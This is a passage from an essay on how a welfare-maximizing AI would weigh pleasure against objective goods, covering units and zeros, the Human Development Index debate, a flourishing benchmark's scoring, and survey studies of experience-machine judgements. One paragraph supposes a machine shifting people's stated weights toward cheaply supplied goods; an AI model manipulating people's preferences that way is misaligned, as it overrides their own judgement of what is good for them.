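A weight has no meaning until someone chooses the units. Suppose a woman can spend a week in one of two ways. The first gives her 10 hours of pleasure and 2 theorems that she understands, and the second gives her 6 hours and 7 theorems. If the AI's designers add hours to theorems, the second week wins by 13 to 12. If they measure pleasure in minutes, the first wins by 602 to 367. They can undo the change by dividing the weight on pleasure by 60, so when the goods are summed, choosing the unit and choosing the weight are one decision. Equal weights are therefore not automatically impartial, because which weights count as equal depends on the units.

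Multiplying hours by theorems avoids this problem. The first week scores 20 and the second 42. In minutes the scores are 1,200 and 2,520, and the second week still ranks higher, because changing the unit multiplies every score by the same amount.

Multiplying mood by goods requires scales with a true zero. Suppose a mood of 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and one life has a mood of 2 and 8 units of goods, while another has a mood of 4 and 5 units of goods. The products are 16 and 20, so the second life is better. If the designers had put 0 at the worst imaginable misery, 10 points lower, the moods would be 12 and 14, the products would be 96 and 70, and the first life would be better. Adding mood and goods ranks the first life higher on both scales, because that ranking depends on the difference between the moods, which stays at 2. The ranking by product depends on their ratio, which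 falls from 2 to about 1.17.

If a machine can choose how many lives to create, the sum also needs a true zero. On the first mood scale, a life of mild misery with no goods in it scores −2, so creating it lowers the total. On the second, the same life scores 8, so the machine has a reason to create as many such lives as it can.

Pleasure has a natural zero at the neutral point. The zero for an object's worth is less obvious, but under a joint requirement it determines whether enjoying the object counts at all. When Kagan suggests that every sensory pleasure might be enjoyment of the goodness of one's body, he in effect raises the worth of bodies from zero to slightly above it, so a life of bliss counts toward wellbeing again.

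Multiplying pleasure by goods also gives bad results when both are negative. A life with −3 units of pleasure and −4 of goods would score 12, while a pleasant life with 3 of each would score 9. Designers can prevent this by counting every negative amount as zero, but then agony and boredom get the same score.

### The Human Development Index

Economists have already had this argument about the Human Development Index, a formula in official use that scores countries on health, knowledge and standard of living. The index describes living conditions rather than individual wellbeing, and nobody proposes it as a target for a maximizer. But its history shows what happens when people choose a formula for its general shape and only then look at the exchange rates it implies between its components.

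The Human Development Index first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*. Life expectancy, for example, is scaled between 20 and 85 years, and income per person between 100 and 75,000 international dollars. These limits fix each scale's unit and zero. The resulting scores are L for longevity, S for schooling and Y for income. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) gives both the old and new formulas for combining them. Before 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean, (L + S + Y)/3. Since then it has been the geometric mean, the cube root of L × S × Y, which is still the formula in UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025). The new formula still includes an arithmetic mean, because S is the unweighted average of two measures of schooling.

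Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, explains that the main change to the index was to drop the assumption of perfect substitutability, which let a country make up for a loss in one component with a gain in another at a fixed rate. Under the old formula, a gain of 0.01 in longevity was always worth 0.01 in income. Under the new one, it is worth 0.01 × Y/L, so the rate depends on the country's current scores for income (Y) and longevity (L).

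In a country with L at 0.4 and Y at 0.01, an extra year of life expectancy adds 1/65, or about 0.015, to L, a rise of nearly 4%. Raising Y by the same percentage has the same effect on the index, and that takes an increase of only 0.0004. Under the old formula, Y would have had to rise by forty times as much to match the extra year.

Zimbabwe was close to this position. In the VoxEU column *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion calculates that the index implicitly valued an extra year of life expectancy there at $0.51, less than 0.3% of the country's mean income in 2008. A policy that raised income by 52 cents per person a year and shortened lives by a year would have counted as progress. Zimbabwe is the extreme case, but the switch lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries. A World Bank blog post traces Zimbabwe's figure to the lower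 limit for income, which happened to be very close to what Zimbabweans earned. Presumably nobody at the UN believed that a year of life was worth 51 cents, but their choice of that limit implied it.

The index also puts an oddly high value on extra schooling. Ravallion finds that this value is now many times schooling's economic return. Some critics would go back to summing the components, because a sum gives an extra year of life the same credit in a poor country as in a rich one.

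Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, reports that Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index for the UN, claimed that its implied trade-offs were not relevant to it and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. But Rodriguez also agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion reasonably found this puzzling. If trade-offs are a reason to reject the old index's sum, they must also be open to inspection in the new index's product. A hybrid theorist is in the same position if she rejects pluralism because enough bliss could make up for having no friends, and then declines to defend the trade-off rates in her own formula.

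Rodriguez's position does have some support. Ravallion proposed replacing the index with one from another family, and *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this family has clearly more sensible trade-offs, while the official index ranks countries more sensibly. A formula with absurd trade-offs can still rank existing countries well because none of them is trading years of life for 52 cents, but a maximizer would look for such trades.

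### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Some AI evaluation now uses the same kind of formula. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, developed under the direction of the technology company Gloo, that tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions. It grades answers on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. It doesn't test whether people who follow the advice end up better off. According to the paper, that would require a study of people over time.

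Each of the seven dimensions gets three scores. The first is the share of factual questions the model answers correctly. The second is the average grade that other language models, acting as expert judges, give its written answers on that dimension. The third is the average grade those judges give its answers on other dimensions, when they consider those answers relevant. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three scores, and then of the seven results, to stop strength in one area from hiding weakness in another. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall and 43 on faith.

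The formula matters less here than the list of headings. The plain average of o3's seven scores is 73, barely higher than the geometric mean, while leaving out faith would raise the geometric mean to 78. The benchmark builds on a framework by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, and Hilliard and colleagues report that he saw connection with a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a principal component of it. He did not regard financial stability as an end in itself either. In the benchmark, each counts for as much as happiness. The list of headings therefore commits the benchmark to a view about what a good life consists of, as opposed to what leads to one.

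A geometric mean makes it harder for a model to compensate for a poor score in one dimension with high scores in others, but it prevents this only when a score is zero. Hilliard and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that models cannot compensate in this way. The mean depends on the percentage change in each dimension, so at o3's scores one more point on faith raises it about as much as two more on finances. A model with 43 on faith and 100 on everything else would get about 89, compared with 92 under a plain average. The benchmark's threshold for strong alignment is 90, which Hilliard and colleagues concede is somewhat arbitrary, so whether such a model passes depends on the kind of mean.

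Setting negative scores to zero also affects the result. Scores under the judges' rubric can range from −103 to 32.5. The benchmark turns every negative score into 0 and rescales the rest to a maximum of 100, so harmful advice gets the same score as a useless refusal. It then takes a plain average over the written answers in each dimension. Nine answers that score 90 and one dangerous answer that scores 0 average 81, so the geometric mean that was supposed to penalize the zero is calculated from the 81 instead.

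Gloo has since made a second version, which shows that designers can fix the list, the weights and the formula without settling the ranking. In Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), the general and Christian versions share 807 questions, the seven dimensions and the geometric means, but the judges have secular expertise in one and a Christian outlook in the other. The leading models scored 13 to 22 points lower on the Christian version. All 36 models in the company's next report, Gloo (2026), also scored lower on it. GPT-5.5 Pro was among the leaders on the general version, with 83 or 84, but scored 70 on the Christian one, where GPT-5.2 shared the lead with 78. The judges were language models, and the company reports that it cannot control how they change, so small differences mean little. Still, two groups of judges can give meaning the same weight and disagree about which answers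 have more of it.

### Weights that people set themselves

Designers could avoid choosing weights by letting each person choose her own. This fits the spirit of *Positive Alignment*, which warns against treating wellbeing as "a single objective to maximize" when people ought to shape their own lives.

The designers would still choose the list. If icicles aren't on it, the icicle fanatic can't give them any weight, and if they are, the theory is close to a desire theory. The designers also have to decide whether a person may give an item zero weight. If Ira may give friendship zero, then the theory implies that friendship does him no good, and an objective list theorist will say that the machine has got his wellbeing wrong. If the designers require everyone to give friendship at least a tenth of the total weight, they have overruled him. Many people also have no weights to report. A woman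 may love her brother and enjoy her work without ever having had a view on how much of one she would trade for the other, and her answer may depend on how the machine asks.

A machine that serves many people also has to compare their scores. Suppose a swimmer gives pleasure a weight of 0.9 and knowledge 0.1, and a historian does the opposite. If a unit of pleasure takes one unit of resources and a unit of knowledge takes four, a unit of resources can add 0.9 to the swimmer's score but at most 0.225 to the historian's. A machine that adds up their scores gives everything to the swimmer. The designers could rescale the scores so that each person's best possible life counts as 1. Then the historian gets as much credit as the swimmer for the same share of her best life, but a person whose tastes are much harder to satisfy has as strong a claim on resources as one who is easily pleased. Either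 policy depends on a judgement about how to compare one person's good with another's, which can't be derived from their weights.

Manufactured approval is a problem here too. A machine that can influence people's weights has an incentive to shift them towards whichever components of wellbeing take the fewest resources to provide, and new minds have no weights until somebody gives them some.

### Ranges of weights and goods that nobody can compare

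A theorist may find it absurd to say that a unit of goods is worth exactly 4 units of pleasure. She could say instead that it is worth between 2 and 6, and that one life is better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. The table applies this to three lives from the budget model.

| Life | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pleasure, no goods | 100 | 100 | 100 |
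| 50 pleasure, 12.5 goods | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| No pleasure, 25 goods | 50 | 100 | 150 |

None of these lives beats another at every weight, so the theory leaves them unranked. That may be correct, but an agent built to pick the outcome with the highest score can't choose among them without a further rule. If it chooses the life whose lowest possible score is highest, it produces only pleasure. If it chooses the life with the highest possible score, it produces only goods. If it tries to minimize the most it could fall short of the best available life, it splits the resources evenly, since the even split falls short by at most 25 and the others by up to 50. The designers have avoided choosing a weight, but what the machine does now depends on which rule it follows.

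They also need a rule about sequences of choices. A machine that may switch freely between unranked options could start with 101 units of pleasure, exchange them for 25 units of goods, and exchange those for 100 units of pleasure. Neither exchange makes things worse under the theory, yet the machine ends up with one unit of pleasure less than it started with, which is worse whatever the right weight is. To avoid this, it has to remember what it gave up and refuse anything worse. The problem doesn't arise if it chooses once among whole futures.

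The endpoints of the range are also weights that someone has to choose. With a range of 2 to 3.9, the life of pure pleasure ranks highest at every weight. Widening the range to accommodate more theories gives the AI less guidance. A range wide enough to be fair to everybody would have to include the hedonist's weight of zero, and weights high enough to satisfy someone who thinks no amount of pleasure makes up for lost friendship. With a range that wide, the theory can rank one life below another only if the first has less of one good and no more of the other.

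Some philosophers would accept this because they think the goods can't be compared at all. Taken strictly, that is hard to believe, since almost anyone would give up a second of mild pleasure for a lifelong friendship and think herself better off. Someone who accepts that comparison, but not comparisons between more evenly matched options, has accepted a range of weights, even if she can't say where it ends.

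When incomparable options really are close, a natural way to choose is to let fondness tip the balance, as Wall and Sobel suggest. A woman who could be a cellist or a surgeon might be better off as a cellist because she is fonder of the cello. This seems right for people who already exist. But for minds the AI has yet to design, whoever decides what they will be fond of would also be making this choice.

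The machine could instead keep things as they are unless a change is better at every weight. Under strict incomparability, it would then never reduce a person's pleasure or goods. Someone with 40 units of pleasure and 10 of goods would keep at least that much of both, which would really protect people alive now. But if the machine had 1,000 units of resources to spend on her, the rule would let it give her 960 units of pleasure and leave her goods at 10. On a theory that counts only goods, she would get 4% of what the machine could have provided, so the rule fails the outcome test.

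Perhaps the most sensible rule is for the machine to stop and ask the people affected when its theory doesn't determine what to do. That might work well for living people, although they would need a way to settle their own disagreements. An agent that does this is no longer a welfare maximizer in the sense used so far, and any good result would be due to asking people.

### Why commitment may be no fault

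A hybrid theorist can accept nearly all of this and keep the view. Kagan and Raz offer their views as accounts of what wellbeing is, in competition with hedonism, and nobody faults hedonism for being a theory. The sceptic's argument counts against people who hoped a hybrid would let them avoid judging what wellbeing is, but it has no bearing on whether a hybrid theory is true. If wellbeing does depend on both enjoyment and worth, a designer who refuses to commit to that will build a worse AI.

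The theorist can also point out that hedonism has exchange rates. Hedonists value friendship at exactly zero, apart from the pleasure it causes, and zero is as precise a weight as four. They also need a rate between intensity and duration, and another between pleasure and pain. Bentham's rule that an hour of pleasure equals two hours half as intense is a choice, and many hedonists might doubt it.

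This reply is fair, but a hedonist can explain why she gives other goods zero weight, since she believes that only pleasure benefits anyone. Nothing comparable explains why the weight on goods should be 4 and not 5. Heathwood observes that a theory with a single good has less trouble comparing benefits, and that fewer people doubt there are facts to discover about amounts of pleasure. A strict joint requirement is an intermediate case. If both conditions are necessary, bliss without worth scores nothing, but that gives no guidance about the exponents.

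Adjustable weights also make it easy to fit a hybrid theory to our intuitions. Woodard notes that a theorist can tailor an objective theory to fit any set of convictions about cases, if necessary by drawing fine distinctions between the cases. A hybrid theorist who agrees with Heathwood about the concert can get the verdict she wants by raising the exponent on enjoyment above 1.46, so that verdict is no evidence for her theory. Better evidence would come from cases she hadn't used to set the exponent.

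Judgements about ordinary lives can support an exchange rate between pleasure and goods without showing which formula is right. In a life with 50 units of pleasure and 12.5 of goods, one more unit of goods is worth 4 of pleasure under both a sum that gives goods a weight of 4 and a product with equal exponents. Careful judgements about lives like that could show that 4 is about right and still not favour either formula. For a life with 98 units of pleasure and half a unit of goods, the sum's rate is still 4 and the product's is 196. Very few people have lived a life like that, but a machine that maximized the wrong formula could produce a great many such lives.

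## What people's judgements say about the parts and the weights

Philosophers defend hybrid theories mainly by describing a life and judging how well it goes for the person living it. Hooker did this with Ajay's nightcap, and Sarch with the achiever who feels nothing. The judgements used to be mostly the philosophers' own, but since about 2010 researchers have asked much larger groups about similar cases. A designer might hope to learn from the answers whether the parts of wellbeing count separately or only together, and how much weight each should get.

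Heathwood thinks people can judge an imagined case without observing anything, because whoever invents the case stipulates the facts. That works only if people accept those facts when judging the case, and many don't.

### Who would enter the experience machine

Much of this research concerns Nozick's experience machine, which offers a simulated life. Most people who read his version of the story say they would refuse it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, this doesn't prove that contact with reality benefits anyone, since most people could value something that isn't valuable. The better argument is that people value reality because it is good for them, and that nothing else explains their refusals as well. The main rival explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

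De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested for this bias by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been simulations and that they could now unplug. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. When their real life was in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine because they are attached to the life they know, so their refusals are not evidence that they value reality.

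The prison result is weak evidence for this, because someone who cared a lot about reality might still prefer a pleasant simulation to prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and wealthy. But choosing that life would also have meant losing everyone they knew, and Basil Smith, who ran his own surveys in 2011, thought this made a difference.

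For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers had first-year students each read one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine ignored the terms of the offer, for example by worrying that it would break down. Weijers then changed the story in steps, and he reports the size of each effect in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Removing distracting details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what the students themselves should do, added 12. Making Boris a man who has already unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, so that neither option is the status quo, added another 12. In that last version, 55% of 77 students thought the machine was best for him.

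Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris would enjoy himself far more in Weijers's machine than in reality, so someone who thinks pleasure and reality both benefit people could choose the machine for him. Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Participants may also have been hedging. Boris would lose no enjoyment by living in reality, so they could choose it in case reality matters, as someone might take the route past fine architecture in case beauty matters.

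Taken at face value, the two results fit a sum in which pleasure and reality both count. On that view, the real life is better when the two lives are equally pleasant, and the machine life is better when it is sufficiently more pleasant. An amplifying hybrid also fits the results. The strict joint requirement fits less well. Boris's friends in the machine don't exist and his achievements never happened, so on this requirement his pleasure in them should do him no good. A defender could reply that Boris would still do some real thinking in the machine, or that his real life was unpleasant enough to be worse than nothing, in which case a machine life worth zero would be an improvement.

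Weijers later tested how much of reality's appeal comes from the people in it. In an online survey of 140 Americans, using a cleaned-up version of Nozick's offer, 42% said they should accept. Among 101 others who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% said they should accept. This suggests that many people value reality more for their relationships than for its own sake, which fits a list theory that counts friendship as a good. Answers also varied with factors that have little to do with wellbeing, since people more interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept. That finding is tentative because Weijers checked many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons.

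A variation by Hindriks and Douven (2018) is a better test of hybrid theories. They replaced the machine with a pill, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these are different choices, because the pill changes how a person feels but not what she perceives. That difference makes the pill useful here, because a woman who takes it keeps her real friends and achievements and feels extra pleasure that doesn't depend on them. According to Kagan, that pleasure does her no good, yet about half the respondents would choose it. They may have hoped it would help them enjoy what they already had.

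### Happiness against success

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024) tested the three pure theories against one another. They recruited 1,253 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each of them one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The stories varied one of his happiness, his success or whether he had wanted that career, and kept the other two constant. Participants rated how well his life went for him from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

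| What varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Professional success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Happiness, success and getting the career he wanted all affected Richard's rating, but going from high to low happiness lowered it by 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 for success and 1.0 for getting the career he wanted. In a second study, with 1,128 people, happiness conflicted with the other two factors. In one story, Jenny was a happy ballet teacher in a small town who had always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she had become that ballerina but was miserable. Across three professions, happy people without what they wanted averaged 5.57, and unhappy people who had it averaged 3.71. Happy people without great achievements averaged 5.02, and unhappy people with them averaged 3.89.

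Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people are pluralists who give happiness the most weight. They acknowledge that Jenny's happiness in one story may be more extreme than her success in the other, which would make the comparison unfair. They therefore rely more on a regression, which estimates how closely people's ratings of a life followed their ratings of its happiness, success and satisfied wants. In the stories that set happiness against success, the estimate was 0.57 for happiness and 0.20 for success.

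The study is good evidence that unhappiness seems very bad for people, but weaker evidence about objective goods, because it used professional success and fame to represent them, and many list theorists would choose knowledge or friendship instead. The small-town Jenny goes bowling with her friends and teaches children to dance. A list theorist might think she has more of the goods that matter than the star does, and a joint theorist could agree, since she also enjoys them.

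The studies also lack the comparison needed to tell a sum from a hybrid. Testing whether success does more for a happy person than for an unhappy one requires ratings of all four combinations of happiness and success. The second study includes only happy people without success and unhappy people with it. The happy people would rank higher under either a sum that gives happiness more weight or a product with a larger exponent on happiness. The unhappy achiever's score of 3.89 doesn't show that achievement counts without enjoyment, because nobody rated an equally unhappy person who had achieved nothing, and she might have scored 3.89 as well.

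Kneer and Haybron (2019), as summarized by Bronsteen and colleagues, paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Participants' judgements depended much more on the state of mind, although circumstances also had a sizeable effect. In another story, a man is cheerful because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Learning of the deception affected participants' judgements of whether he had a "good life" more than their judgements of whether he was happy, so the weight people give to circumstances depends partly on which of these the researcher asks about.

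### Whether the parts add or interact

The most direct evidence on how the parts combine concerns meaning, which Susan Wolf thinks requires both attraction and worth. Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson (2021) tested ordinary judgements of meaning in six experiments with a total of 2,539 participants. Participants thought a person's feelings, such as interest and fulfilment, and the objective conditions of her life, such as her effects on others, contributed independently to meaning. They thought positive feelings added meaning even when the feelings came from a senseless activity, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. But they didn't think people engaged in morally bad activities had meaningful lives, even if those people felt fulfilled.

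People's ratings can fit a sum even when the value they are rating is a product, so the finding that the two parts contribute independently is weaker evidence for a sum than it seems. Suppose enjoyment and worth are each either 1 or 10, and the true value is their product. The four combinations then have values of 1, 10, 10 and 100. If people rate the lowest as 1 and go up one point for every tenfold increase in value, their ratings will be 1, 2, 2 and 3. Raising either factor from 1 to 10 then adds one point to the rating whatever the other factor is, as it would in a sum.

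The dictionary case doesn't have this problem. If copying the dictionary has no worth, multiplying by its worth gives zero whether the copyist is bored or delighted, and two equal values should get the same rating on any scale. So this result is better evidence against the strict joint requirement than the general finding. A defender could say that careful copying has a little worth, as Kagan says of a healthy body. That would protect the theory, with the usual drawback that other trivial pleasures would count too.

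The results for bad activities point the other way. If pleasure simply added meaning, people should judge a villain's life somewhat more meaningful when he is fulfilled. His wickedness seems to cancel this effect. An amplifying hybrid could explain this by giving fulfilment positive value when its object is good or neutral and none when its object is evil. But people may be reluctant to say anything nice about a villain, and if Heathwood is right about meaning, these judgements needn't apply to wellbeing.

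### Weights from stated choices

Economists have a method for estimating weights directly. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues wanted a better basis for official measures of wellbeing. Britain's statistics office asks four questions, about life satisfaction, happiness yesterday, anxiety yesterday and whether the things people do feel worthwhile. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, the economists doubt that four are enough. A longer list makes the weights more important, and they observe that official proposals contain almost nothing about weights, so people who use the figures end up applying arbitrary ones.

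Benjamin and colleagues began with a theory on which a person's utility, meaning her overall wellbeing as her preferences reflect it, depends on many "fundamental aspects" of her life. They compiled a long list of aspects from the work of psychologists, philosophers and economists. Then they asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of bundles, each with specified levels of some of the aspects. If one bundle offers slightly better health, the other offers slightly more freedom, and most people choose the first, then a small improvement in health is worth more to them than a similar one in freedom. With enough such choices, an economist can estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect is worth relative to the others. These quantities, called relative marginal utilities, are the weights an index needs.

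Benjamin and colleagues found that people put a high value on aspects of life related to family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction. Happiness is one of several important aspects here, whereas it dominated the judgements about Richard and Jenny. The two results may be compatible, because people asked how well a stranger's life goes are probably thinking only of the stranger, while people choosing for themselves may care about their families, or about acting on their values, even at some cost to their own wellbeing.

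The method also presupposes a particular account of wellbeing, because it treats what people prefer as a measure of how well off they are. A hedonist would say that health and security are valuable because they prevent suffering, and that respondents who choose them are choosing pleasure indirectly. An objective-list theorist might say that people give knowledge too little weight. Neither has to change her view in response to the estimates, although both might use them to predict what people will vote for.

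The weights describe small changes to lives people might have, so they don't show how the aspects combine. In the toy theory E + G + 2EG, an extra unit of goodness is worth 1 + 2E, which is 7 to someone whose enjoyment is 3 and only 1 to someone who enjoys nothing. A survey with equal numbers of both would report an average weight of 4. An economist could look for the interaction by estimating the weights separately for happy and unhappy respondents. A difference would be evidence for an amplifying hybrid, but it could also have another cause, such as unhappy people needing sleep or money more urgently than knowledge.

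### Judging lives that nobody has lived

Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the idea that philosophers judge strange cases better than other people do. Philosophers who chose reality misimagined the experience machine, for example by doubting that it would work, about as often as other people did (46% against 39%). They were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story. Philosophers also differ from the public about wellbeing. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which only 13% of philosophers accepted hedonism and 19% accepted desire satisfaction. Someone can reject hedonism and still give pleasure the most weight, so the two groups' views don't directly contradict each other, but a designer would have to decide whose opinion to use.

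Public opinion is relevant evidence about wellbeing if Rosati and Sumner are right to tie a person's good to what she does or could care about. But most of these surveys used students or online workers in a few rich countries. *Perceptions of a good life* (Willroth, Pfund and colleagues, 2024) used probability samples, which select people at random from a population, with 4,041 Americans and 381 Japanese, but it asked which factors matter most for a good life, which includes more than wellbeing. Answers may also change over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that as virtual reality becomes familiar, most people might stop preferring reality to the experience machine. A welfare maximizer that fixed its weights in 2014 could then be acting on a prejudice, or on an insight that people had since lost.

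*How to Study Well-Being* proposes alternating between philosophical argument and experiments, revising the concept of wellbeing until it suits a particular purpose. This is sensible for a health survey, where a poor concept can be replaced next year. For a welfare-maximizing AI, someone has to choose that purpose, and the sceptic about neutrality will point out that this choice is another judgement about what matters.

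Survey estimates of the weights may also be too imprecise for the designers. In the budget model, a machine maximizing a sum switched from pleasure to goods at a weight of 4. If a very good survey put the weight at 4.1, give or take 0.3, a government could use that estimate to compare two health policies, but the designers still couldn't tell which kind of mind their machine would make. A product is less sensitive to small errors in its exponents, but nobody has shown that people's judgements follow a product in lives with very little knowledge or a thousand times the usual pleasure. Weijers told his students that the experience machine was "vastly more enjoyable", and each had to guess how much more.

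According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill would compare very different pleasures by asking "competent judges", people who had experienced both. No human has experienced the bliss that a designed mind might feel, so the only competent judges would be minds that somebody had already built, and their preference between bliss and friendship would depend on how their designers had made them.
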